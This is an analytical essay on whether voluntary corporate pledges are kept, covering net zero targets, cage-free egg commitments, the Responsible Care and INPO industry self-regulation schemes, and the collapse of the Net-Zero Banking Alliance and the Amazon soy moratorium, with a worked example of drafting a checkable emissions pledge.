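In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) tested whether these targets change anything in their first few years. They compared companies before and after adopting a target with companies that had not yet adopted one, matching them on size, emissions, quality of climate management, region and sector. Matching left 906 firms. Adopters' emissions tended to fall relative to the others', especially two to three years after the announcement, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest reduction from no effect. A separate set of about 200 large emitters, with better data, showed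 a larger fall in emissions per unit of output, but it was too small for matching.

The same method gave mixed results for how companies were run. Companies without targets caught up on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, so the adopters' lead shrank. The adopters made more progress on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price. Some of this progress began in the year before the announcement, mainly among the companies that adopted targets in 2021. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets were neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative, and may have formalised changes already under way.

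That conclusion seems reasonable, though the study ends in 2023, when most of the targets were only a few years old. Its advice is more useful for judging a pledge now. The study recommends paying less attention to the headline promise and more to interim targets, investment plans and transition plans. A company can miss an interim target while the people responsible are still in office.

### Cage-free eggs

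Animal welfare groups have spent more than a decade persuading hotels, restaurants, supermarkets and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A typical pledge names a housing standard and a year by which all of the company's eggs must meet it. It needs no baseline, and the company cannot claim success by selling a factory or growing faster than its emissions, as it can with some emissions pledges. The company only has to report what share of its eggs is cage-free, though outsiders still depend on purchase records because they cannot tell from the finished food how the hens were kept.

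The main count of fulfilled cage-free egg pledges comes from the annual report of the Open Wing Alliance. The Humane League, an American campaign organisation, founded this coalition of 84 animal protection groups in 2016 (Sustainable Food Business, *Majority of companies meet 2025 cage-free egg commitments, report finds*). According to the alliance's 2025 report, companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% the year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

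This rate is much higher than the 61% for the 2020 emissions targets, but its standard for success is easier to meet. The alliance counted pledges fulfilled by July 2025, so a company that was due to finish in 2022 but finished in 2024 would count as a success. The rate also gives a small restaurant group the same weight as a supermarket chain that buys far more eggs. The campaigners who compile it have an interest in showing that their campaigns work, although they also have a strong interest in exposing companies that fall behind.

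A later count, in Polanco's *Tactics In Practice* (2026), found that by 2 February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of cage-free pledges due before 2026. This count includes the many pledges due in 2025, which the 92% leaves out. If the two counts cover similar companies, then companies must have fulfilled a much smaller share of the 2025 pledges than of the earlier ones. Some companies that missed the 2025 deadline may just be late, since the count came little more than a month after it.

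Companies retreated from egg pledges too. An early review by the funder Open Philanthropy found that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017, and that Disney and Hilton had only partly fulfilled theirs. More recently, the hotel group Radisson reported low fulfilment of its 2019 pledge for 2025 and removed the deadline (Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*). Among American food and drink manufacturers, most had followed through, but some had deleted their policies and others had stopped reporting (The Humane League, 2026). Companies can therefore withdraw quietly even from a pledge with a simple standard and a fixed date.

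The difference is that someone kept a list of the original pledges. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) starts from those pledges and names companies in three sectors, so a company that deletes its policy stays on the list. The firms that dropped their 2020 emissions targets, by contrast, received no press coverage for doing so. A climate campaigner could compile a similar list, but would have to examine each company's accounting to find out which ones had missed their targets.

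The high fulfilment rate for earlier deadlines is weak evidence about what companies do when a promise becomes expensive to keep. Bird flu pushed American egg prices to record highs in early 2025, shortly before many pledges fell due, and The Humane League described prices as stable again in 2026. But the fulfilment rates don't show what individual companies paid or whether they went back to caged eggs for a time. And the pressure to break a pledge comes from the extra cost of a cage-free egg over a caged one, which need not rise when all eggs become expensive.

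Laws also helped. Ten American states have banned battery cages for laying hens, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. A company that sells food in a state with a sales ban has to buy cage-free eggs there whether or not it pledged to, and each ban gives farmers a reason to convert more barns. About 48% of American laying hens now live outside cages, up from 10% a decade ago (BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026)), which makes the remaining pledges easier to keep.

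The Better Chicken Commitment, a second pledge from the same movement, covers chickens raised for meat. It asks companies to buy slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space, among other changes. It too has published standards and deadlines, and campaigners follow it closely. Polanco found that companies had fulfilled only 6% of these pledges due before 2026, compared with 64% for eggs. Slower-growing birds eat more feed and take longer to reach market, so the commitment is expensive, and it has had less help from legislation. Precise wording and close tracking made the misses visible, but on their own they did not create consequences serious enough to prevent them.

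### Rewriting a vague target

Suppose that Harrow also wants to make a climate pledge, and its marketing department proposes this:

> Harrow aims to halve its carbon footprint by around 2035, subject to market conditions.

Almost any result would be compatible with that sentence. It doesn't give a starting year or say whose emissions count, and "around 2035" could mean 2038. "Aims to" makes the whole thing an aspiration, and market conditions will always provide an excuse. A checkable version is longer:

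> In 2025 Harrow's factories, vehicles and purchased energy caused 200,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. Harrow will emit no more than 150,000 tonnes from these sources in 2030 and no more than 100,000 tonnes in 2035. It will not count carbon credits towards these limits. If it buys or sells a business, it will adjust the 2025 total by that business's 2025 emissions and change both limits in proportion. By 31 March 2031 and 31 March 2036, Harrow will publish the audited total for the previous year on the front page of its website, with the word "met" or "missed". It may weaken this pledge only with twelve months' public notice and the written consent of its independent reviewer. It will report against the original limits even if it later adopts new ones.

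The 200,000-tonne baseline needs a fixed calculation method, which Harrow should publish in an appendix. Flexible accounting alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by a factor of about two (IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026)). If Harrow could choose a new method in 2035, it might halve its reported footprint without cutting emissions. Whenever it changes the method, it should recalculate the baseline and show the results under both methods.

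Harrow could also lower its emissions total by selling a factory, even if the factory went on emitting as before under its new owner. If the factory had emitted 60,000 tonnes in 2025, the sale would cut Harrow's total by 30%. Under the rewritten pledge, the sale lowers the baseline to 140,000 tonnes and the limits to 105,000 and 70,000, so it doesn't count as progress. If Harrow buys a competitor, the baseline and limits rise, so the purchase itself doesn't cause a miss.

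The limits are absolute amounts because an intensity target, such as emissions per litre of paint, can be met while total emissions rise. If Harrow halved its emissions per litre and tripled its sales, it would emit 50% more than before. An intensity target may still suit a company that expects to grow by taking business from dirtier rivals. Such a company should explain this in its pledge and publish its total emissions as well.

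Leaving out the resins and solvents that Harrow buys makes the pledge less ambitious, since they may cause more emissions than its factories. But Harrow can't measure those emissions as reliably, and a dispute about suppliers' figures could make it impossible to say whether the whole pledge had been met. A separate target for suppliers would prevent that dispute from affecting the part that outsiders can check.

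The 2030 limit lets outsiders see a result after five years instead of ten. It also makes it harder for managers to leave all the work to their successors. Harrow might add yearly progress figures, but promising a cut every year would be unwise because a cold winter or a busy factory could cause a miss that means little.

The duty to publish addresses the problem that Jiang and colleagues found with the 2020 targets. If Harrow says nothing by 31 March 2031, it has broken a second promise, and anyone can prove it by checking the company's website. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions results on set dates, as they do with earnings, so that reporters and investors know when to look. Fixed dates also make a miss easier to admit, because when every company has to publish a result, an admission no longer singles out the firm that makes it. One company's pledge, however,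 can make such admissions routine only in its own reports.

The amendment rule allows honest changes. Tatlow recommends that companies explain changes in plain language, keep old targets public and publicize a change as widely as the original pledge. Harrow's promise to keep reporting against the old limits is a further safeguard. Harrow loses little by doing so if its new target is stricter, and readers can see from the old figures if it is trying to escape its pledge. The independent reviewer should be someone who would not gain from a weaker pledge.

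The American power company Constellation Energy has promised carbon-free electricity generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements", as Aldy and colleagues report. Constellation does depend on both, but this wording lets it argue after almost any miss that policy or technology fell short. A tighter clause would name the law or technology the company needs, set a date by which it must be available, and specify how much extra time the company may take if it is not.

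A company that accepts wording like this may choose an easier target. Harrow's managers might offer 170,000 tonnes for 2030 instead of 150,000 if they know they will have to publish the word "missed". A drafter should therefore compare the proposed limit with what Harrow would probably emit without any pledge. If the company already expects to reach 170,000 tonnes by replacing old boilers, the pledge will not reduce its emissions further, even though outsiders can check whether it was met.

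## Having industry peers check and punish

Campaigners could name the companies that broke their promises about meat chickens but had little power to penalize them. Competitors sometimes have more power, and two American industries tried to use it after disasters. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO could make its members change how they ran their plants, but Responsible Care apparently did not reduce its members' pollution.

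### Why rivals would police one another

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Careless companies therefore damaged the reputations of careful ones too.

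Suppose that Harrow and 19 other paint makers share a bad reputation. If one of them spends $10m on a safer factory, the industry wins back $40m of business, spread evenly. The company that spent the money gets only $2m of that, so no company would do it alone. If all 20 did it, each would spend $10m and gain $40m. But any one of them would do better still by letting the other 19 pay, since it would save $10m and lose only $2m. An industry code therefore has to make shirking cost a company more than $8m. If the other companies can prove only 40% of cases, the penalty in each proven case has to exceed $20m.

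A code without penalties may even attract the wrong members. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company can point to the code after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The dirtiest companies have the most use for that protection. In 1990, companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies.

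### A code that members marked themselves

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices and set standards for procedures, not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

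Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

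To find out whether membership made a difference, King and Lenox used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared the 1987 to 1996 emissions of 3,606 factories with those of others of similar size in the same line of business.

Their first model compared members with non-members, adjusting for differences such as size and how dirty their sector was. Members improved more slowly. The second model used fixed effects to compare each company or factory with itself over time. This removes any lasting differences between companies that the data do not record, such as more careful reporting of emissions. In this model, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect.

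The second model's estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period. Few did, so the model could easily have missed a real effect. Together the models give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and weaker reason to think it slowed them down. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But non-members' progress sped up after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace.

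Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons a firm might join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local regulators make Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant becomes part of the programme too, although nothing has changed there.

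With this method they found no reduction in members' pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

The estimate they published in 2013 is about twice as large. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution intensity by 15.1%, relative to similar plants. The working paper's 7–9% covered only air pollution and appeared only in some versions of the analysis, whereas the published figures are the main result and come from a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Pollution across that sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of decline.

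If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would make the programme look better than it was, so this can't explain the increase. A likelier explanation is that membership relieved companies of outside pressure to clean up. Members may also have got what they wanted from the programme. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme.

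### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same programme may have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The larger figure may be unreliable. The data contained only 304 accidents, and the slides for the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the result was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.7 of just the kinds that the codes addressed, which is impossible.

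Responsible Care may still have done more for safety than for pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and liability, and managers can often do it just by paying attention. The programme gave them some reason to pay attention, since chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and face their counterparts at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, and the law left several pollutants unregulated, so a company might get nothing back for the expense. If this explanation is right, the programme worked where keeping the promise paid for itself, but failed when companies were under commercial pressure to break it.

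### Bringing in outside auditors

The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, leaving little of the promise voluntary (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Under the new rules, independent auditors had to certify each member's management systems. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

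The published version of the study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Khanna and Vidovic worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

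The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, not how much it emitted, so a company with weak goals could pass. These results therefore don't show that outside inspection is useless. The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the evidence on that standard is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified factories cut pollution more than others, and another in which certification had no such benefit. It is safer for a drafter to have the auditor measure the thing promised. Harrow's auditor, for example, should test the paint as well as read the company's solvent policy.

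### How INPO inspects and grades

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visits each American nuclear plant to examine its equipment, procedures, training and management. INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts had taken part. The visiting engineers bring useful ideas back to their own plants, so the utilities that lend them also benefit.

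INPO presents its findings in person to the utility's chief executive and grades the plant from one (best) to five. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive's account of INPO's annual meeting from Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). All the chief executives attend, and INPO's president shows each utility's name and grade on a screen. Those with a one receive praise and a plaque. By the time the fours and fives appear, the discussion has turned to what is wrong with their plants. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". According to Claims Journal, attendance is mandatory, and executives with poor results have to explain to the others how they will improve.

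During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems. Its best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric over the Peach Bottom plant. INPO's inspectors found that managers there did not enforce standards and that headquarters gave them little support. A year later the inspectors found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives privately, but the next inspection still found many faults. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticized the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

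INPO used to send its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language guarded, because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt written criticism. INPO later restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its president told the Deepwater Horizon commission in 2010 that discussions had become more candid as a result. But people living near a plant can't find out if it has a grade of four or check that its owner fixed the faults.

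### Shared losses and a regulator

Poor grades can also cost owners money, because the industry's collective insurer considers them when it sets a reactor's insurance costs. Owners can't go without insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, requires at least $1.06bn of property cover at each site. World Nuclear News doesn't report how much a grade changes the cost, so it is hard to say whether executives feared the expense or mainly the embarrassment.

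The owners also insure one another, so a badly run plant is a financial risk to every other member. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can demand ten times each member's annual premium if it needs more money, although it has never done so, according to the rating agency AM Best.

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, extends this to harm to the public. Each large plant carries private liability insurance, and since amendments in 1975 the owners of all large reactors have had to share any damages above what that insurance covers, up to a limit. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, put the total cover at $13.4bn in October 2020, when 94 reactors were operating and the private insurance stood at $450m. The owners' share of that total works out at about $138m per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.4bn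 for an accident at another company's plant.

Shared losses make it harder for a careless company to pay others to overlook its carelessness. In the earlier example of a $400m deposit, the company needed to pay off only one customer. A utility that wanted other utilities to tolerate its dangerous reactor would have to compensate all of them for the risk, and fixing the reactor would probably be cheaper.

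Legal liability has so far been a remote threat to the utilities. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71m, which the plant's own insurance covered. The limit on liability also leaves others to bear most of the cost of a catastrophe, since the 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200bn of damage. The utilities had more to fear from losing their whole business. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can close all its nuclear plants after one accident because it has other ways to make electricity. They contrast this with banking, which governments regard as too important to shut down, and where firms have had less reason to restrain one another.

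Only the NRC can order a plant to close. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice told the NRC what it had found. The NRC then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced about 63% of their maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by five-sixths. INPO's president presented these figures to the Deepwater Horizon commission as evidence that the institute's approach worked.

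They are weak evidence that INPO caused the improvement. Nearly all the utilities joined at once, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did in the chemical industry. Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in the improvement but list several other causes. The NRC changed its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and larger companies with more experience took over many plants. State regulators also began to reward owners for higher output. The plants with the worst record of unplanned outages before the accident improved most after it, as one would expect if INPO put pressure on laggards, but pressure from the NRC could have had the same effect.

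Safety was also profitable for much of this period, because a plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity. Under traditional price regulation, owners recovered their reasonable costs and had little to gain by pushing a plant too hard. Taylor and Wolak warn that open electricity markets could change this. In Texas in the summer of 2011, prices reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have given up almost $3m for every hour it stayed shut for a safety check. Compliance at such times would be better evidence of INPO's strength than decades of good results under regulated prices.

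Even the Peach Bottom case doesn't show what peers can achieve alone. The NRC had ordered the plant shut in 1987 after operators were found asleep on duty, so Philadelphia Electric was already facing serious consequences for its failings when the industry panel criticized its managers.

Chemical executives also had to account for themselves to their peers, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain why INPO had more force than Responsible Care. One difference is that INPO's members discussed what inspectors had seen, while the chemical executives discussed reports that companies had written about themselves. INPO also had far fewer members (26 by 2015), and they stood to lose much more from one another's mistakes. Neither code gave outsiders a legal right to enforce it, as the Bangladesh factory safety accord did for unions, so pressure on a company determined to lag behind had to come from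 its peers or the government. King and Lenox suspect that the NRC explains the difference, and suggest that industry codes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Comparing two industries can't prove this, but it is hard to find anything in INPO's record that contradicts it.

### Copying INPO elsewhere

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the commission investigating the disaster recommended that oil and gas companies set up a private body to develop and enforce safety standards, but did not expect that body to be enough. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, called INPO a "great success" but said it complemented government regulation rather than replaced it. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* also called for the industry to transform its safety culture alongside government oversight.

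James Ellis, who ran INPO at the time, later explained in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries have struggled to copy it. He wrote that the utilities had several advantages: they served separate regions and competed little, used nearly identical technology, had no trade secrets to protect from a visiting engineer, and had been through a single crisis that threatened them all. Oil companies, by contrast, compete for the same fields and guard what they know about them.

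In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about AI. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can serve an important function by using developers' own expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

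Their conclusion seems right for sharing safety knowledge, where a company gains from taking part. It is less convincing for promises that would make a developer lose its lead over a rival, because AI developers lack most of the advantages on Ellis's list. They compete for the same customers, their methods are valuable secrets, and few would let a competitor's engineers inspect an unreleased model. Developers could instead jointly pay for a permanent staff of inspectors who work for none of them and are allowed to take serious findings to a regulator. This would reduce much of the secrecy problem, but the inspectors would still need a regulator with the power to act on their findings.

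## Promising alone or together with competitors

Nuclear utilities could accept INPO's inspections partly because they served separate regions and had few customers to lose to one another. Paint makers, banks and grain traders compete for customers, so a company that makes an expensive promise alone may lose business to a rival. A joint pledge avoids this if enough competitors sign it and stay in it. A large joint pledge among banks and another among soy traders collapsed between 2025 and 2026, both after politicians turned against them.

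### What a joint pledge adds

Suppose again that replacing the solvent adds 40 pence to the cost of a litre of Harrow's paint. If Harrow switches alone and raises its price, builders who mostly care about price will buy elsewhere. If all five of the country's paint makers switch, they can all charge more. Harrow may sell slightly less because paint is more expensive, but it loses no sales to its competitors unless one of them secretly goes back to the solvent.

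### How a joint pledge unravels

When some companies leave, staying can become harder for the rest. Each maker that openly returns to the solvent gives builders another place to buy cheaper paint. Critics can also focus on the remaining members.

Suppose a hostile state government costs the members a total of $60m a year through investigations and cancelled contracts, split equally among those who remain. The five companies value membership differently because some have customers who care more about the pledge.

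| Company | Yearly value of membership | Members left | Yearly cost to each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11m | 5 | $12m | leaves |
| B | $14m | 4 | $15m | leaves |
| C | $19m | 3 | $20m | leaves |
| D | $29m | 2 | $30m | leaves |
| E | $50m | 1 | $60m | leaves |

All five companies leave, even though four of them would have stayed at $12m each. If membership had been worth $13m to company A instead of $11m, nobody would have left.

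The least willing member therefore has a lot of power, because the others may agree to weaken the pledge if they foresee what will follow A's exit. A weaker pledge that attracted only $50m of pressure would cost each company $10m, and A would stay. But the company that cared most about the original promise might then see little point in belonging.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with United Nations backing. Members pledged to align their lending, investment and capital markets business with net zero emissions by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak.

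Six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and early January 2025, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. Canada's six largest banks followed before the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025). In April the alliance relaxed its requirement that banks aim strictly at limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

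Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left that month in protest. Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), wrote in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* that it left because a majority of members had voted for less strict requirements. Despite the weaker rules, big European banks soon left too, with HSBC and Barclays leaving in July and early August, and UBS soon after. On 27 August the alliance announced a vote on ending its membership model, and in October the remaining members voted to close it immediately. Its guidance on setting targets remained, with references to the alliance's signatories changed to "banks".

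These events fit the example fairly well, but they don't prove that one exit caused the next. The banks faced some of the same political pressure, and several might have left regardless of what the others did. The April concession still seems to have been a poor bargain, since it drove out a committed member and failed to keep three much larger ones.

A similar alliance of asset managers survived by loosening its requirements. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it stopped requiring members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050. It said the change reflected "jurisdictional realities" and made room for members from more markets (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). The initiative relaunched in late February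 2026 with weaker climate targets (Gratton, Argus Media, 2026).

### What the banks did with their own targets

A bank that leaves an alliance can keep its own target, and many departing banks still had climate policies. But *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, found that the 36 large banks it assessed had reduced their climate ambition overall in the past three years. Some cancelled commitments, targets or policies, and none of the banks that the centre had assessed throughout those years set a new 2030 target in 2026. Gratton adds that NatWest removed some of its bans on financing oil and gas producers, and that the campaign group ShareAction accused HSBC and Santander of weakening commitments to move money away from polluting clients.

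Campaigners argue in a report quoted by Common Dreams that the alliance's closure "freed banks to further unwind from climate targets". That may be partly true, but the TPI Centre found that banks' target-setting for particular industries peaked in 2022 and 2023, before banks began leaving. By 2026, banks also had less reason to set new targets for 2030, which was only four years away.

Beyond banks, Net Zero Tracker found that 92% of the 4,062 governments and companies it follows kept the same or a similar target status in 2026. This is evidence against a general collapse of targets, but not against a collapse of the interim promises behind them.

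### The Amazon soy moratorium

The soy traders' pledge was narrower than the banks' and much easier to check. In 2006, under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the main traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly deforested land in the Brazilian Amazon. The cut-off date eventually became July 2008. The Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* reports that satellite images and the government's farm registry showed where farmers had cleared forest, traders had to stop buying from farms in violation, and independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year.

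A farmer who lost these buyers had few others to sell to. The two trade associations in the pact accounted for about 90% of the Amazon's soy market, according to a report by the pact's monitoring group, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. No bank alliance had as much control over borrowers, who could look for another lender or sell bonds.

*Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that in 2018 farmers still grew soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cut-off date. Much of the problem was soy that traders bought through intermediaries, because only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date and compliance with the moratorium into the relevant contracts.

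Researchers agree that the moratorium saved forest but disagree on how much. *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* which found that deforestation linked to soy fell by 35% over the first decade, sparing 1.8m hectares. The study's authors included staff of WWF-Brazil and of Greenpeace, which had supported the pact. The paper on indirect sourcing also estimates that 1.8m hectares were spared from 2006 to 2016, plus or minus 0.9m.

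Villoria, Garrett and colleagues reached a lower figure in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (2022), using a model of world agricultural trade. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing between 2011 and 2016, or about 82,000 a year, but that about half of this moved elsewhere in Brazil, leaving a net reduction in clearing of 194,000 hectares within the country. Clearing could move because the places where the traders bought at least three-quarters of the soy contained only 10% of Brazil's forests. Very little clearing moved abroad, since most of the lost production shifted to existing farmland in the United States.

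The moratorium cost the traders little for most of the time it was in force. The area planted with soy more than tripled while it was in place, because farmers could expand onto land cleared before 2008, much of it cattle pasture. The moratorium's long survival is therefore weak evidence that traders would have kept to it if it had cost them more.

### How the soy pact ended

Mato Grosso, Brazil's top soy-producing state, put serious pressure on the moratorium with a law that restricted tax incentives for participating companies from 1 January 2026. On 5 January, Abiove, the trade association whose members include Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi, announced that it was withdrawing from the moratorium (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

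State auditors found that grain traders received tax incentives worth about 4.7bn reais between 2019 and 2024, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025). ADM and Bunge received about 1.5bn each. The head of the state's soy growers' association, citing state estimates, told the Associated Press that the incentives were worth 4bn reais a year, which is about five times the yearly average of the auditors' total. Even at the lower figure, the incentives gave the largest traders a strong reason to leave the pact.

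The traders also had less to lose than in 2006. Villoria and colleagues report that the European Union's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18% in 2011 to 9% in 2017, while China's rose from 68% to 82%. European buyers, who had helped bring about the moratorium, therefore had less business to withdraw. The traders had renewed the pact in 2016 without an end date, on the understanding that it would last until members agreed it was no longer needed, but any member could leave without penalty or notice.

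The traders also faced a threat from Brazil's competition authority, Cade. In August 2025 it ordered them to suspend the pact while it investigated whether they had formed a cartel. Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court later froze the investigation and the related lawsuits, one of which sought more than 1bn reais in compensation.

On 12 August 2026 the court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ended those cases, but it upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that restrict tax incentives and land donations for companies in such pacts. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja*, reports Dino's reasoning that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, while states may decide which companies to subsidise. The court's president, Edson Fachin, disagreed about the subsidies, arguing that states should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting more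 than the law requires. Three other justices thought Cade should have judged the moratorium.

The traders won the legal argument after they had left the moratorium. Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). The *Science* study projects up to 1.4m hectares of extra deforestation by 2035. Growers point out that deforestation alerts fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026, but that period includes only a few months after the traders withdrew.

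### The competition-law problem

Competition law generally forbids rivals from fixing prices or shutting out a customer or supplier together. A joint pledge can look much like such an agreement, because it works by ensuring that no member offers the cheaper alternative. If five paint makers agree to drop a legal solvent, builders pay more and can't buy the old paint from any of them.

In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 American states began investigating the six banks that later left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, on the theory that its members had agreed to deprive fossil fuel companies of credit. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three asset managers had raised energy prices by using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The asset managers denied it. Some members of Congress also alleged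 that belonging to the banking alliance broke antitrust law, as Jessop reported for Reuters.

The banks' defenders reply that each member set its own targets and made its own lending decisions, so nobody had agreed to refuse a loan. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how loosely the alliance bound its members. A joint pledge that left them less freedom would be more useful but harder to defend legally. The banks stayed for two years after the states began investigating and left only when the political risk had grown, which suggests that the legal theory alone did not drive them out.

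In Brazil, growers accused the soy traders of acting like a cartel. The *Science* study compared the prices farmers received in municipalities inside and outside the moratorium and found no systematic difference, which is good evidence that traders did not use the pact to underpay farmers in general. Equal prices don't rule out harm to farmers who cleared forest legally and then could not find a buyer. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear 20% of their land, but the moratorium allowed no new clearing for soy. This loss was probably small, however, because the study found that farms already growing soy had only 60,000 hectares left that they could legally clear and plant.

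Companies drafting a joint pledge can lower the legal risk by limiting the agreement to the harm it is meant to prevent. They should each set their own prices and output, let any competitor join, and send sensitive data to an independent monitor instead of to one another. In the United States, they can also ask the Department of Justice for its view before they sign. These steps would not have stopped a state from withdrawing the soy traders' tax break, which it was entitled to do.

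### Making a promise depend on rivals

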